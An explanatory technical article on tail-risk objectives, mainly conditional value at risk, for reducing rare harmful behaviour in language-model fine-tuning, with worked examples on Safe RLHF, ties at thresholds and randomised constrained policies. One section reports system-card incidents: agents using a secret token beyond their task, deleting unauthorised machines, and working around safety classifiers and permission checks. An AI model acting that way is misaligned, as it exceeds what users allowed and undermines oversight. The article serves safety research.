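# Tail-risk objectives for reducing rare harmful behaviour: CVaR-constrained reinforcement learning and the need for randomisation and memory

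## Training on average reward and what it leaves of rare harm

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, something scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Usually the goal is the highest average score. A tail-risk objective gives weight to the worst results, either instead of the average or in addition to it. The best-studied one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. Such objectives matter to developers of language models because a model can score very well on average and still, on rare occasions, do something seriously harmful. Whether ordinary training alone would remove those failures depends on the details of how it works.

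### A language model as a decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a numerical reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state's probability depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state until the process ends produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, and some versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities.

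*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models fit this frame. A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, including the prompt. The action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens. The transition involves no chance, because the chosen token is always added to the end of the text. A trajectory is one complete response, which ends when the model emits a stop marker or reaches a length limit. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when a separate scoring model grades the whole response.

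In this setting, randomness comes only from the draw of the prompt and the model's sampling of tokens. For an agent, meaning a language model that also runs commands and reads their output, the trajectory is the whole episode, and the environment adds further randomness. For example, a server may be down or a file may have moved.

### The standard fine-tuning objective

The score generally comes from human judgements. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and a reward model learns to give each response a number $r$ such that the probability of preferring the first to the second is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model's policy $\pi$ to solve

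$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. The first term is expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, which penalises moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model can drift into text that exploits mistakes in the reward model, or collapse into a few repetitive answers.

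Both terms are averages over the model's responses, so a harmful response with probability one in a million has a weight of one in a million in each.

### Why rare failures survive

When training maximises average reward, small frequent gains can outweigh a rare large loss. Suppose an agent with a cleanup job can either delete what looks like the right directory immediately, for a score of 1, or ask the user first, for a score of 0.9 because asking is slower (the numbers are invented). Once in 10,000 jobs the directory is the wrong one, and deleting it scores −100. Deleting without asking then averages 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 100, or about 0.99, so the policy with the highest average never asks. Asking would have the higher average only if the loss exceeded roughly 1,000.

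A developer who knows the possible disasters in advance and writes the score by hand can set the loss at 1,000. This is harder with scores learned from comparisons, because they depend on how reliably people prefer one response to another and have no direct link to the damage a response does. If people prefer an acceptable response to a rude one 99 times in 100, the formula above puts the two scores about 4.6 apart. If they prefer it to a dangerous one 999 times in 1,000, the gap is about 6.9. The dangerous response may be thousands of times worse than the rude one, but its penalty is only about 50% larger.

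When a model writes a single response, reducing rare harm often requires no sacrifice of average reward, because the harmful response scores worse than a harmless response to the same prompt. The difficulty lies with the training procedure, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. The common algorithms draw responses from the current model, score them, and raise or lower the probability of those responses according to their scores. Training therefore lowers the probability of a bad response directly only when the model happens to produce it during training. Otherwise its probability can fall only indirectly, because other responses become more probable (the total must stay at one) or because the model generalises from similar bad responses that did come up.

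So the signal weakens as failures become rarer. In the simplest case, a model has a separate adjustable number for every possible response, and a softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. A failure with probability $p$ appears in a share $p$ of the samples, so the average update to its number is proportional to $p$. An update of a given size also changes a small probability $p$ by an amount proportional to $p$. The failure rate therefore falls at a speed proportional to $p^2$, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as much training as the last. Real models share parameters across responses, and a model that learns to avoid an insult in one sentence will probably avoid it in others, so this calculation probably overstates the training they need.

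Zhao and colleagues tested the effect on DistilGPT2, a small and old language model. They gave it the single prompt "This man is a", let it add at most two tokens, and rewarded it for text that a toxicity classifier rated as harmless. A bad output was any that contained a word from a fixed list, mostly swear words. With only two tokens, they could compute the total probability of bad outputs exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Two standard algorithms cut that probability quickly at the start and then hardly at all. A method that sought out bad outputs kept reducing it, to a much lower final level. The average reward of all the methods was nearly identical, so anyone watching only the average would have seen no difference between the models. One prompt and two tokens are far simpler than a deployed system, so the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how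 large its effect is in practice.

### The arithmetic of scale

A failure that occurs once in a million queries would occur about a thousand times in a billion, and Zhao and colleagues point out that deployment may involve billions of queries. Training would seldom encounter such a failure, since a run that samples 100,000 responses has roughly a one in ten chance of containing it at all. An evaluator would need about three million samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), adds another possible reason for rarity. A system that meant to subvert human supervision might misbehave only in the few cases where supervision was going to fail, and ordinary small benchmarks cannot measure such events directly.

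Rare harmful behaviour by agents is already frequent enough to measure. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each earlier conversation fixed, had the new model produce the final turn while another language model simulated the tools, and used an automated monitor to grade the behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching off monitoring. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher (0.063 per cent of tasks), and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 (0.135 per cent). In one flagged case, the user had asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that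 service.

An incident with GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to the invented cleanup job. According to OpenAI's system card for the model (2026), a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model could not find those names where it looked, picked three other machines without asking, killed their active processes and forcibly removed working directories. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions.

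At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. That figure is rough, because one language model simulated the tools and another did the grading, and OpenAI warns against treating internal results as a direct measure of safety outside the company. Serious flags would also have little effect on an average, because milder flags, at severity 1 or 2, occurred on 13.62 per cent of Astra's tasks. If an average harm score counted each mild flag as 1 and each serious one as 10, the serious flags would make up less than 5 per cent of the total. Each would have to count for more than 200 for them to make up half. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mostly to overeagerness to finish the task and a permissive reading of instructions. This is consistent with a training signal that rewards finishing on nearly every run and penalises overreach only occasionally, though it does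 not prove that the objective is the cause.

### A limit on expected cost

Researchers first adapted safe reinforcement learning to RLHF by giving harm its own score and capping that score. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators also labelled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. From these labels the team trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm. Training pushes the cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones.

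What Dai and colleagues wanted was the highest expected reward subject to $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every response the model could give. They judged that guarantee hard to reach with reinforcement learning and relaxed it to a condition on the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0,$$

where the adjustable number $d$ makes the limit tighter or looser. To solve it they used a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, a price on harm. Training alternates between improving the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and updating $\lambda$, which rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a small open model of the time, made it both more helpful and more harmless in the eyes of human evaluators. The formulation has lasted: *Safe Inference-Time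 Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) restates it, with the KL penalty added, as its own starting point.

Chaudhary and colleagues object to the relaxation because, when the limit applies to an average, the low costs of safe responses can offset the high costs of harmful ones. Suppose 95% of one model's responses are very safe, with a cost of −2 each, and 5% are harmful, with a cost of 20 each. Its average cost is −0.9. A second model gives only mildly safe responses, with a cost of −0.5 each. If $d$ is 0.7, so that the average may not exceed −0.7, the first model passes and the second fails, even though only the first gives harmful responses. Tightening the limit does not solve the problem, because a model can meet a tighter limit by making its safe responses even safer.

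Stronger statistical guarantees do not solve this problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and provides a guarantee that holds with high probability. This is useful, but the guarantee covers only the average, so a model that meets the limit can still give five harmful responses in a hundred.

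If the cost cannot go below zero, safe responses can no longer offset harmful ones. Replacing $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$ gives every safe response a cost of exactly zero, so the first model's average becomes 1 while the second's is 0. Limiting this average to zero is equivalent to the original requirement, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if harmful responses have zero probability. A small positive limit still bounds how often severe harm can occur. If the average cannot exceed 0.01, for example, at most one response in a thousand can have a cost of 10 or more.

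However, frequency still trades off against severity. One response in a hundred with a cost of 1 uses up that limit of 0.01, and so does one in ten thousand with a cost of 100. A developer who considers the second case much worse needs an objective that depends on how bad the worst responses are.

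## Conditional value at risk: the average of the worst outcomes

To estimate CVaR at α = 0.05, where α is the fraction of outcomes that count as the worst, a developer could run a policy 1,000 times, sort the runs by cost, which measures harm, and average the 50 highest costs. Safe runs outside that group cannot offset the harmful ones inside it. In the earlier comparison under Safe RLHF's limit, the model that passed despite its harmful responses has a CVaR of 20 at this level, and the mild model that failed has a CVaR of −0.5.

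The measure comes from finance, where the outcomes are portfolio losses and it is also called expected shortfall or average value at risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a formula for minimising it efficiently, and researchers now use the same formula to train language models.

### Value at risk and the tail beyond it

Let $C$ be the cost of one run of a policy, with higher numbers meaning more harm. $C$ is random because the prompt, the model's sampling and (for an agent) the environment all vary. For an agent, $C$ is the total cost over a whole episode. The CVaR of that total is a static risk measure, meaning that it is computed once, from the start of the episode. A nested risk measure, which is applied again at every step, is a different quantity.

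The definition of CVaR starts from a threshold, the value at risk (VaR):

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{z:\ \mathbb{P}(C>z)\le\alpha\}.$$

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the lowest number that at most a fraction α of runs exceed. VaR became popular enough for regulators to write it into financial rules, but it does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are. If every cost above it became a hundred times larger, VaR would stay the same. Rockafellar and Uryasev found an example while adjusting a portfolio of Japanese shares and options. One version had a 95% chance of making at least a certain gain, so its VaR at α = 0.05 looked excellent, but its average loss in the remaining 5% of cases was nearly six times that gain.

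CVaR is the average over those remaining cases. If costs vary continuously, so that no exact value has a positive probability, a fraction α of runs lies above the threshold and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[C\mid C\ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)\big].$$

### Ties at the threshold

Many runs have the same harm score, because most responses do no harm and score zero, and graders often use only a few whole-number grades. The simple formula then fails, because the fraction of runs at or above the threshold can be much larger than α, and the fraction strictly above it much smaller.

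Suppose, in an invented example, that out of 1,000 responses, 960 have a cost of 0, 30 have a cost of 1, 8 have a cost of 4 and 2 have a cost of 20. At α = 0.02, the tail is the worst 20 responses, which are the ten with costs above 1 and ten of the thirty tied at 1. VaR is therefore 1, and CVaR is (2 × 20 + 8 × 4 + 10 × 1)/20 = 4.1. Averaging all 40 responses at or above VaR would instead give 2.55, and averaging only the ten above it would give 7.2.

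The general definition does what this example does and takes only as much of the tied group as it needs. Writing $v$ for the value at risk,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[C\,\mathbf{1}\{C>v\}\big]+\big(\alpha-\mathbb{P}(C>v)\big)\,v\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{C>v\}$ is 1 when the cost exceeds $v$ and 0 otherwise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, describe this as splitting the atom of probability at the threshold. It makes CVaR change smoothly with the level: α = 0.021 gives almost the same value as α = 0.02. VaR can jump. In the example it is 0 at α = 0.04 and 1 at any level slightly below that.

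If the highest possible cost has a probability greater than α, it fills the whole tail and CVaR equals that cost. Making this outcome less frequent then does not lower CVaR until its probability falls below α.

### Costs, rewards and levels

Many reinforcement learning papers work with rewards, where the worst outcomes are the lowest. The matching quantity is the average over the lowest fraction α, and two changes of sign turn one version into the other:

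$$\mathrm{CVaR}^{\mathrm{low}}_\alpha(R)=-\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(-R).$$

A developer minimises the cost version or maximises the reward version. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the reward version in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, where the outcome is the reward minus the KL penalty, $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. A response can therefore fall in the tail because its reward is low, or because training has made it much more likely than it was under the reference policy.

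Ties need the same care with rewards. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) gives the example of a reward that is spread evenly between 0 and 1 half the time and is 2 otherwise. A common formula adds up all the reward at or below the threshold and divides by the tail fraction. For a tail just over one half, this gives about 2.5, which is more than the highest possible reward, and the result falls as the tail widens to include better outcomes. The corrected definition gives 0.5 at one half and rises to the mean, 1.25, when the tail covers everything.

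Notation for the level also varies. Here α is the fraction of outcomes in the tail, while Rockafellar and Uryasev give the confidence level, the fraction outside it, so their 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05. CVaR equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α shrinks towards zero.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Minimising CVaR straight from its definition is awkward. Each change to the policy moves the threshold, which changes which runs count. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed this difficulty by showing that

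$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\;F(\eta),\qquad F(\eta)=\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big],$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The number $\eta$ acts as a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which costs exceed it.

To see why this works, raise $\eta$ by a tiny amount. The first term rises by that amount. In the second, the excess shrinks by the same amount in every run that costs more than $\eta$, and those runs make up a fraction $\mathbb{P}(C>\eta)$ of the total. The slope of $F$ is therefore

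$$F'(\eta)=1-\frac{\mathbb{P}(C>\eta)}{\alpha}.$$

It is negative while more than a fraction α of runs lies above $\eta$, and positive once less than α does. Since $\mathbb{P}(C>\eta)$ can only fall as $\eta$ rises, the slope never decreases. $F$ is thus convex, with no false minima, and it reaches its lowest value at the value at risk $v$. There,

$$F(v)=v+\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[C\,\mathbf{1}\{C>v\}\big]-v\,\mathbb{P}(C>v)\Big),$$

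and collecting the terms in $v$ gives exactly the definition of CVaR with ties. A tie puts a kink in $F$, where the slope jumps, so the proof in the 2002 paper checks the slopes on each side separately. On the left the slope is $1-\mathbb{P}(C\ge\eta)/\alpha$, on the right it is $1-\mathbb{P}(C>\eta)/\alpha$, and the minimum lies where zero falls between them. If the curve has a flat bottom, any $\eta$ on it gives the right CVaR, and the left end is the VaR.

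For the 1,000 responses above, with α = 0.02, $F$ is 5.1 at $\eta=0$, 4.1 at $\eta=1$ and 5.6 at $\eta=4$. The minimum equals the CVaR of 4.1 calculated by hand, and it occurs when $\eta$ equals the VaR of 1.

A developer can minimise $F$ over the policy and $\eta$ together, without computing the VaR first. Because $F$ contains only an ordinary expectation, the developer can estimate it by averaging over samples. With $\eta$ fixed and one response per prompt, the task is ordinary reinforcement learning with the cost $(C-\eta)_+/\alpha$ in place of $C$. For rewards, the formula becomes the maximum over $\eta$ of $\eta-\mathbb{E}[(\eta-R)_+]/\alpha$.

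Using $F$ also makes it easier to check that CVaR stays within a limit $d$. For every $\eta$, $F(\eta)$ is at least as high as the true CVaR, so a poor choice of $\eta$ can only overestimate CVaR. To show that CVaR is at most $d$, it is therefore enough to find one $\eta$ with $F(\eta)\le d$.

In finance the gain was large, because a portfolio's loss is a weighted sum of the losses on its parts. With a finite set of scenarios, minimising $F$ then reduces to a linear program, which standard software can solve even with many variables. VaR calculated from scenarios can have many local minima, so a search may stop at a poor one. Rockafellar and Uryasev also tried a more general method on the Japanese portfolio, adjusting one of its eleven holdings at a time. It reached six correct digits in fewer than 100 steps, taking less than a minute on a 1990s desktop computer.

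Not all of this carries over to reinforcement learning. The convexity results assume that the decision does not affect the probabilities, just as an investor's choice of portfolio is assumed not to move the market. Křetínský and Meggendorfer point out that in a decision process, the value of each outcome is fixed and the policy changes how likely it is. The formula for CVaR still holds, since it is true of any distribution of costs with a finite mean. But the guarantee that a search will find the best portfolio does not extend to policies, and language models have no such guarantee for average reward either.

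### Coherence and the dual form

Rockafellar and Uryasev also show that CVaR is coherent, which means it meets four conditions. If one policy's cost is never higher than another's, its risk is no higher either. A cost that is always $c$ has risk $c$. Doubling every cost doubles the risk. The risk of two costs added together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last condition. Suppose two independent agents each have a 3% chance of causing a harm of 1. At α = 0.05, each has a VaR of 0, because 3% is less than 5%. Together they have a 5.91% chance of causing at least one harm, so the VaR of the total is 1. A company that used VaR to assess its agents one at a time would conclude it had no risk. The CVaR of each agent is 0.6, and that of the total is about 1.02, which is below the sum of 1.2.

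CVaR has a second formula, its dual form, which describes it as the worst average under a limited change of weights:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{w}\;\mathbb{E}[wC]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w\le\frac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[w]=1.$$

Each outcome may become up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before, provided the probabilities still add up to one. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) expresses this for a sample of $n$ outcomes as weights that sum to 1, with none above $1/(\alpha n)$. The average is worst when the worst outcome gets the maximum weight, then the next worst, and so on until the weights sum to 1. In the sample of 1,000 responses at α = 0.02, the maximum weight is 1/20. The ten worst responses get half the total weight, responses with a cost of 1 get the other half, and the average is again 4.1.

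The dual form shows that CVaR also provides a limited guarantee of robustness to changed inputs. If conditions change after testing, but no outcome becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as common, the new average cost cannot exceed the CVaR measured before the change. The guarantee does not cover outcomes that never occurred under the old conditions.

### Harm that either happens or does not

The simplest way to score harm is yes or no. Let $C$ be 1 if a response is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let $p$ be the probability of harm. If $p$ is at most α, the tail contains all the harmful responses and some harmless ones, so its average is $p/\alpha$. If $p$ is greater than α, harmful responses fill the tail and the average is 1. Hence

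$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\Big\{1,\frac{p}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

Zhai and colleagues proved this for the error rates of image and text classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. They concluded that the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR, so optimising a tail objective cannot produce a better one.

Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, shows that many risk measures besides CVaR have this problem. A yes-or-no outcome is fully described by its probability of failure, $p$, so every measure of its risk is a function of $p$. If that function never falls as $p$ rises, lowering $p$ as far as possible is always a best solution. This holds for VaR and for tilted risk, which weights losses exponentially. With CVaR, other solutions can be equally good, but only because CVaR doesn't distinguish between them. When every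 available model fails more often than α, all of them have a CVaR of 1.

For training a language model, CVaR has a different drawback on each side of α. When the harm rate $p$ is below α, CVaR is $p/\alpha$. Requiring CVaR to be at most $d$ is then the same as requiring $p\le\alpha d$, and subtracting $\lambda$ times CVaR from the reward is the same as subtracting $\lambda/\alpha$ times $p$. A developer could get the same policies by increasing the penalty on average harm. When $p$ is above α, CVaR is worse than the average because it has no gradient. At α = 0.05, a model that does harm 30% of the time and one that does harm 6% of the time both have a CVaR of 1, so reducing the rate from 30% to 6% does not lower CVaR.

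### Harm that comes in degrees

Scores that grade severity help only if α is small enough. If costs are never negative and at most a fraction α of outcomes is harmful, the tail again contains all the harm, and CVaR equals the mean divided by α, however much the severities vary.

Suppose policy A fails 1% of the time, with a severity of 1, and policy B fails 0.1% of the time, with a severity of 8.

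| Level α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.01 | 0.008 | B |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.8 | B |
| 0.008 | 1 | 1 | equal |
| 0.001 | 1 | 8 | A |

At α = 0.01, the tail includes every failure of either policy, and CVaR ranks the two policies in the same order as the mean does. The order reverses at α = 0.008. By α = 0.001, the comparison depends only on how severe the failures are.

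In the last row, Policy A's CVaR at α = 0.001 would still be 1 if the policy failed every time. A developer who looked only at this number would choose a policy that always does minor harm over one that does serious harm once in a thousand runs. Few people would want that, so a tail objective with a small α needs to be combined with a measure that reflects how often failures happen, such as the average cost or the average reward.

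With real failure rates, α may have to be very small for CVaR to respond much to changes in serious failures. In the earlier GPT-6 Astra data, 13.62% of coding tasks had mild flags and 0.063% had serious ones. If these have costs of 1 and 10, CVaR at α = 0.05 is 1.11, because mild flags take up nearly all of the tail. Halving the serious flags lowers it by only 5%, and halving the mild flags does not lower it at all, because enough remain to fill the tail. At α = 0.001, CVaR is 6.67, and halving the serious flags lowers it by more than 40%.

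The grades also have to measure severity. A toxicity classifier's score, between 0 and 1, estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, rather than how harmful it is. Liu and colleagues use such a score to evaluate one of their three tasks. The worst 5% of texts are then the ones rated most likely to be toxic, which need not be the most harmful. CVaR cannot recover differences in severity that a score omits, and scores learned from comparisons omit much of this information.

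### One tail for all prompts, or one for each

With a language model there are two sources of chance, the prompt and the model's own sampling, and the word "worst" is ambiguous until someone decides how to treat them. Pooled CVaR puts every prompt and response together and takes the worst fraction α of the lot:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(C(X,Y)\big),$$

where $X$ is a random prompt and $Y$ a random response to it. Per-prompt CVaR takes the worst fraction α of the responses to each prompt separately, then averages the results over prompts:

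$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(C(X,Y)\mid X\big)\big].$$

Liu and colleagues train on the per-prompt version, in its reward form, and describe the objective of Chaudhary and colleagues in the same way.

The difference can be large. Suppose that 10% of prompts always lead to a harm of 1 and the others never do. At α = 0.1 the pooled CVaR is 1, since the harmful responses make up exactly the worst 10%. The per-prompt CVaR is 1 on those prompts and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.1, the same as the ordinary mean.

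Per-prompt CVaR is never higher than pooled CVaR because the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula minimises over a threshold $\eta$. Pooled CVaR uses one $\eta$ for all prompts, while per-prompt CVaR uses the best $\eta$ for each prompt, which can only lower the minimum. Křetínský and Meggendorfer noted the same effect for a policy that picks at random between two strategies, which is a mixture just as a stream of different prompts is. The CVaR of such a policy is not the weighted average of the two strategies' CVaRs.

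Zhai and colleagues use another order, averaging over the model's randomness first and then taking the worst fraction of inputs. In their example, five classifiers are each right 90% of the time, and at least four of the five are right on every input. If the system picks one of the five at random for each query, no input has more than a 20% chance of an error, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.2. A single classifier with the same accuracy has a CVaR of 1. This is an improvement if the aim is to spread errors fairly over inputs, but 10% of the random system's answers are still wrong, so its pooled CVaR is still 1.

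The table compares all three on two policies that do harm equally often, at α = 0.1.

| Policy | Pooled | Per prompt, then averaged | Worst prompts by average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of prompts always lead to harm | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Every prompt leads to harm 10% of the time | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Per-prompt CVaR therefore penalises unreliable sampling but gives little weight to a topic on which the model is always harmful. If a model always gives the same response to a given prompt, each prompt has only one possible cost, and per-prompt CVaR equals the average cost across prompts. Protecting against rare dangerous prompts requires pooled CVaR or a similar measure.

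With learned rewards, at least, there is still a good reason to compute CVaR separately for each prompt. A reward model only compares responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change its predictions. Its scores for different prompts therefore may not be on the same scale, and pooling them could fill the tail with prompts whose scores happen to be low. A harm score with a fixed zero, such as the output of the cost model in Safe RLHF, is better suited to pooling.

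### Choosing the level

Rockafellar and Uryasev mention three levels commonly used in finance, which correspond to α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. These are conventions, and nothing suggests that they fit harm from language models. Liu and colleagues say that no field that uses CVaR appears to have a universally accepted procedure for choosing α. Regulations set α, or analysts compare results across several values. Energy studies often test levels from 0.1 down to 0.01. Some behavioural researchers have instead estimated α by finding the level at which a CVaR model best predicts people's choices, but nobody has turned this into a rule for deploying language models.

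Liu and colleagues train one model that takes α as an input, so that whoever deploys it can choose more caution for medical advice and less for casual conversation. Because a user could also choose a large α to make the model less careful, for high-stakes uses they recommend allowing only a tested range and logging the choices. Their training levels run from 0.1 to 0.9. Even 0.1 covers a tail about 160 times as wide as the share of Astra's coding tasks with serious flags, so levels like these would suit common failures much better than rare ones.

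A developer who can state a tolerance in words can choose α and the limit $d$ more directly. Since VaR is never higher than CVaR, keeping CVaR at level α below $d$ guarantees that at most a fraction α of outcomes have a cost above $d$. For example, setting α = 0.001 and $d=3$ ensures that no more than one response in a thousand exceeds a severity of 3. The limit is stricter than this requirement because it also restricts how far above 3 the exceptions can go. If costs are never negative, it allows a severity of 30 at most once in 10,000 responses.

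A developer can also limit CVaR at several levels. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that an optimiser can enforce these limits together, each with its own α and $\eta$. For example, one could cap the average cost, the CVaR at 0.05 and the CVaR at 0.001, and the cap on the average would rule out a policy that does minor harm on every run. Checking the smallest level takes the most responses, since only one response in a test of 1,000 falls in the worst 0.1%.

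## Why a limit on tail harm can require a randomised policy

A developer who has chosen a level α and a limit on CVaR still has to find the best policy that meets the limit. If the only goal were the highest average reward, the developer could ignore randomised policies, which sometimes choose by chance between actions in the same situation. Suppose a policy follows one of two other policies, chosen by tossing a fair or biased coin. Its average reward lies between theirs, so the better of the two does at least as well. This argument can fail when the policy must also meet a limit, even a limit on an average.

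### Limits on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process has one or more scores besides the reward, and the policy must keep the average of each within a limit. Safe RLHF's condition on average harm has this form. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), which takes much of its theory from a book by Eitan Altman, gives a small example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. In the left state, the system can stay, for a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. In the right state, it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a safety score of 1. The average safety score must be at least 0.

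Suppose three runs in four start on the left, and the average safety score must be at least 0. A policy that always stays there has an average reward of 0.25 and a safety score of 0.25, so it meets the limit. A policy that always moves has an average reward of 1, but its safety score of −0.5 breaks the limit. Moving one time in three brings the safety score to exactly 0 and the reward to 0.5, twice that of the only deterministic policy that meets the limit. The right probability of moving depends on where runs start, and if they all started on the left, the system could never move without breaking the limit.

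Very little randomness is needed. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, prove under mild conditions that a problem with $J$ limits on expected total cost has an optimal solution that mixes at most $J+1$ deterministic policies. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result by Feinberg and Rothblum that the policies in such a mixture can be chosen so that each differs from the next in only one state. With a single limit, it is therefore enough to mix two policies that differ in one state.

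Allowing only deterministic policies can lose as much value as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst, according to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. It also makes the search harder. With randomised policies and one limit, a linear program finds the answer in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, and no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. The proof turns a map into a decision process in which a deterministic policy picks one road out of each town. It sets limits that a policy can meet only by visiting every town once before returning to the start, and finding such a tour is a classic hard problem.

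### The same effect with a limit on CVaR

Křetínský and Meggendorfer give an example with a single decision. Action a gives a reward of 5 for certain. Action b gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The policy must achieve a mean of at least 6 and a CVaR of at least 2 at α = 0.05. Because these are rewards, CVaR here is the average of the lowest 5% of outcomes, and higher is better.

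| How often the policy plays b | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.05 | Meets both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 5 | No, the mean is too low |
| 25% of the time | 6 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 30% of the time | 6.2 | 2 | Yes |
| 50% of the time | 7 | 0 | No, CVaR is too low |
| Always | 9 | 0 | No, CVaR is too low |

When the policy plays b a quarter of the time, 2.5% of runs get a reward of 0. These make up half of the worst 5% of runs, and the other half get a reward of 5, so CVaR is 2.5. If the policy plays b with probability $q$, the mean is $5+4q$, and CVaR is $5-10q$ until it reaches zero at $q=0.5$. The mean is high enough when $q$ is at least 0.25, and CVaR is high enough when $q$ is at most 0.3, so only policies with $q$ between these values meet both requirements. Memory cannot replace randomisation here, because the only decision comes at the start, when there is nothing to remember.

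A developer might instead maximise the mean, requiring only a CVaR of at least 2. The highest mean is then 6.2, achieved by playing b at random 30% of the time. Without randomising, the highest is 5, because a is the only action that meets the limit.

The advantage of randomising shrinks as α does. With the same two actions and the same floor of 2, the policy can play b with probability up to $6\alpha$ when α is small, which raises the mean by $24\alpha$. The gain is 1.2 at α = 0.05 but only 0.024 at α = 0.001. If the floor applied to every outcome, the policy could never play b, and randomising would not help. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) makes a similar comparison for processes with many steps. Mixing a safe action with one that breaks the limit can be strictly better than any acceptable action alone when the limit applies to an average. Mixing does not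 help when the limit must hold at every step, even under the worst transitions allowed, because the policy still violates the limit on the runs where it takes the unsafe action.

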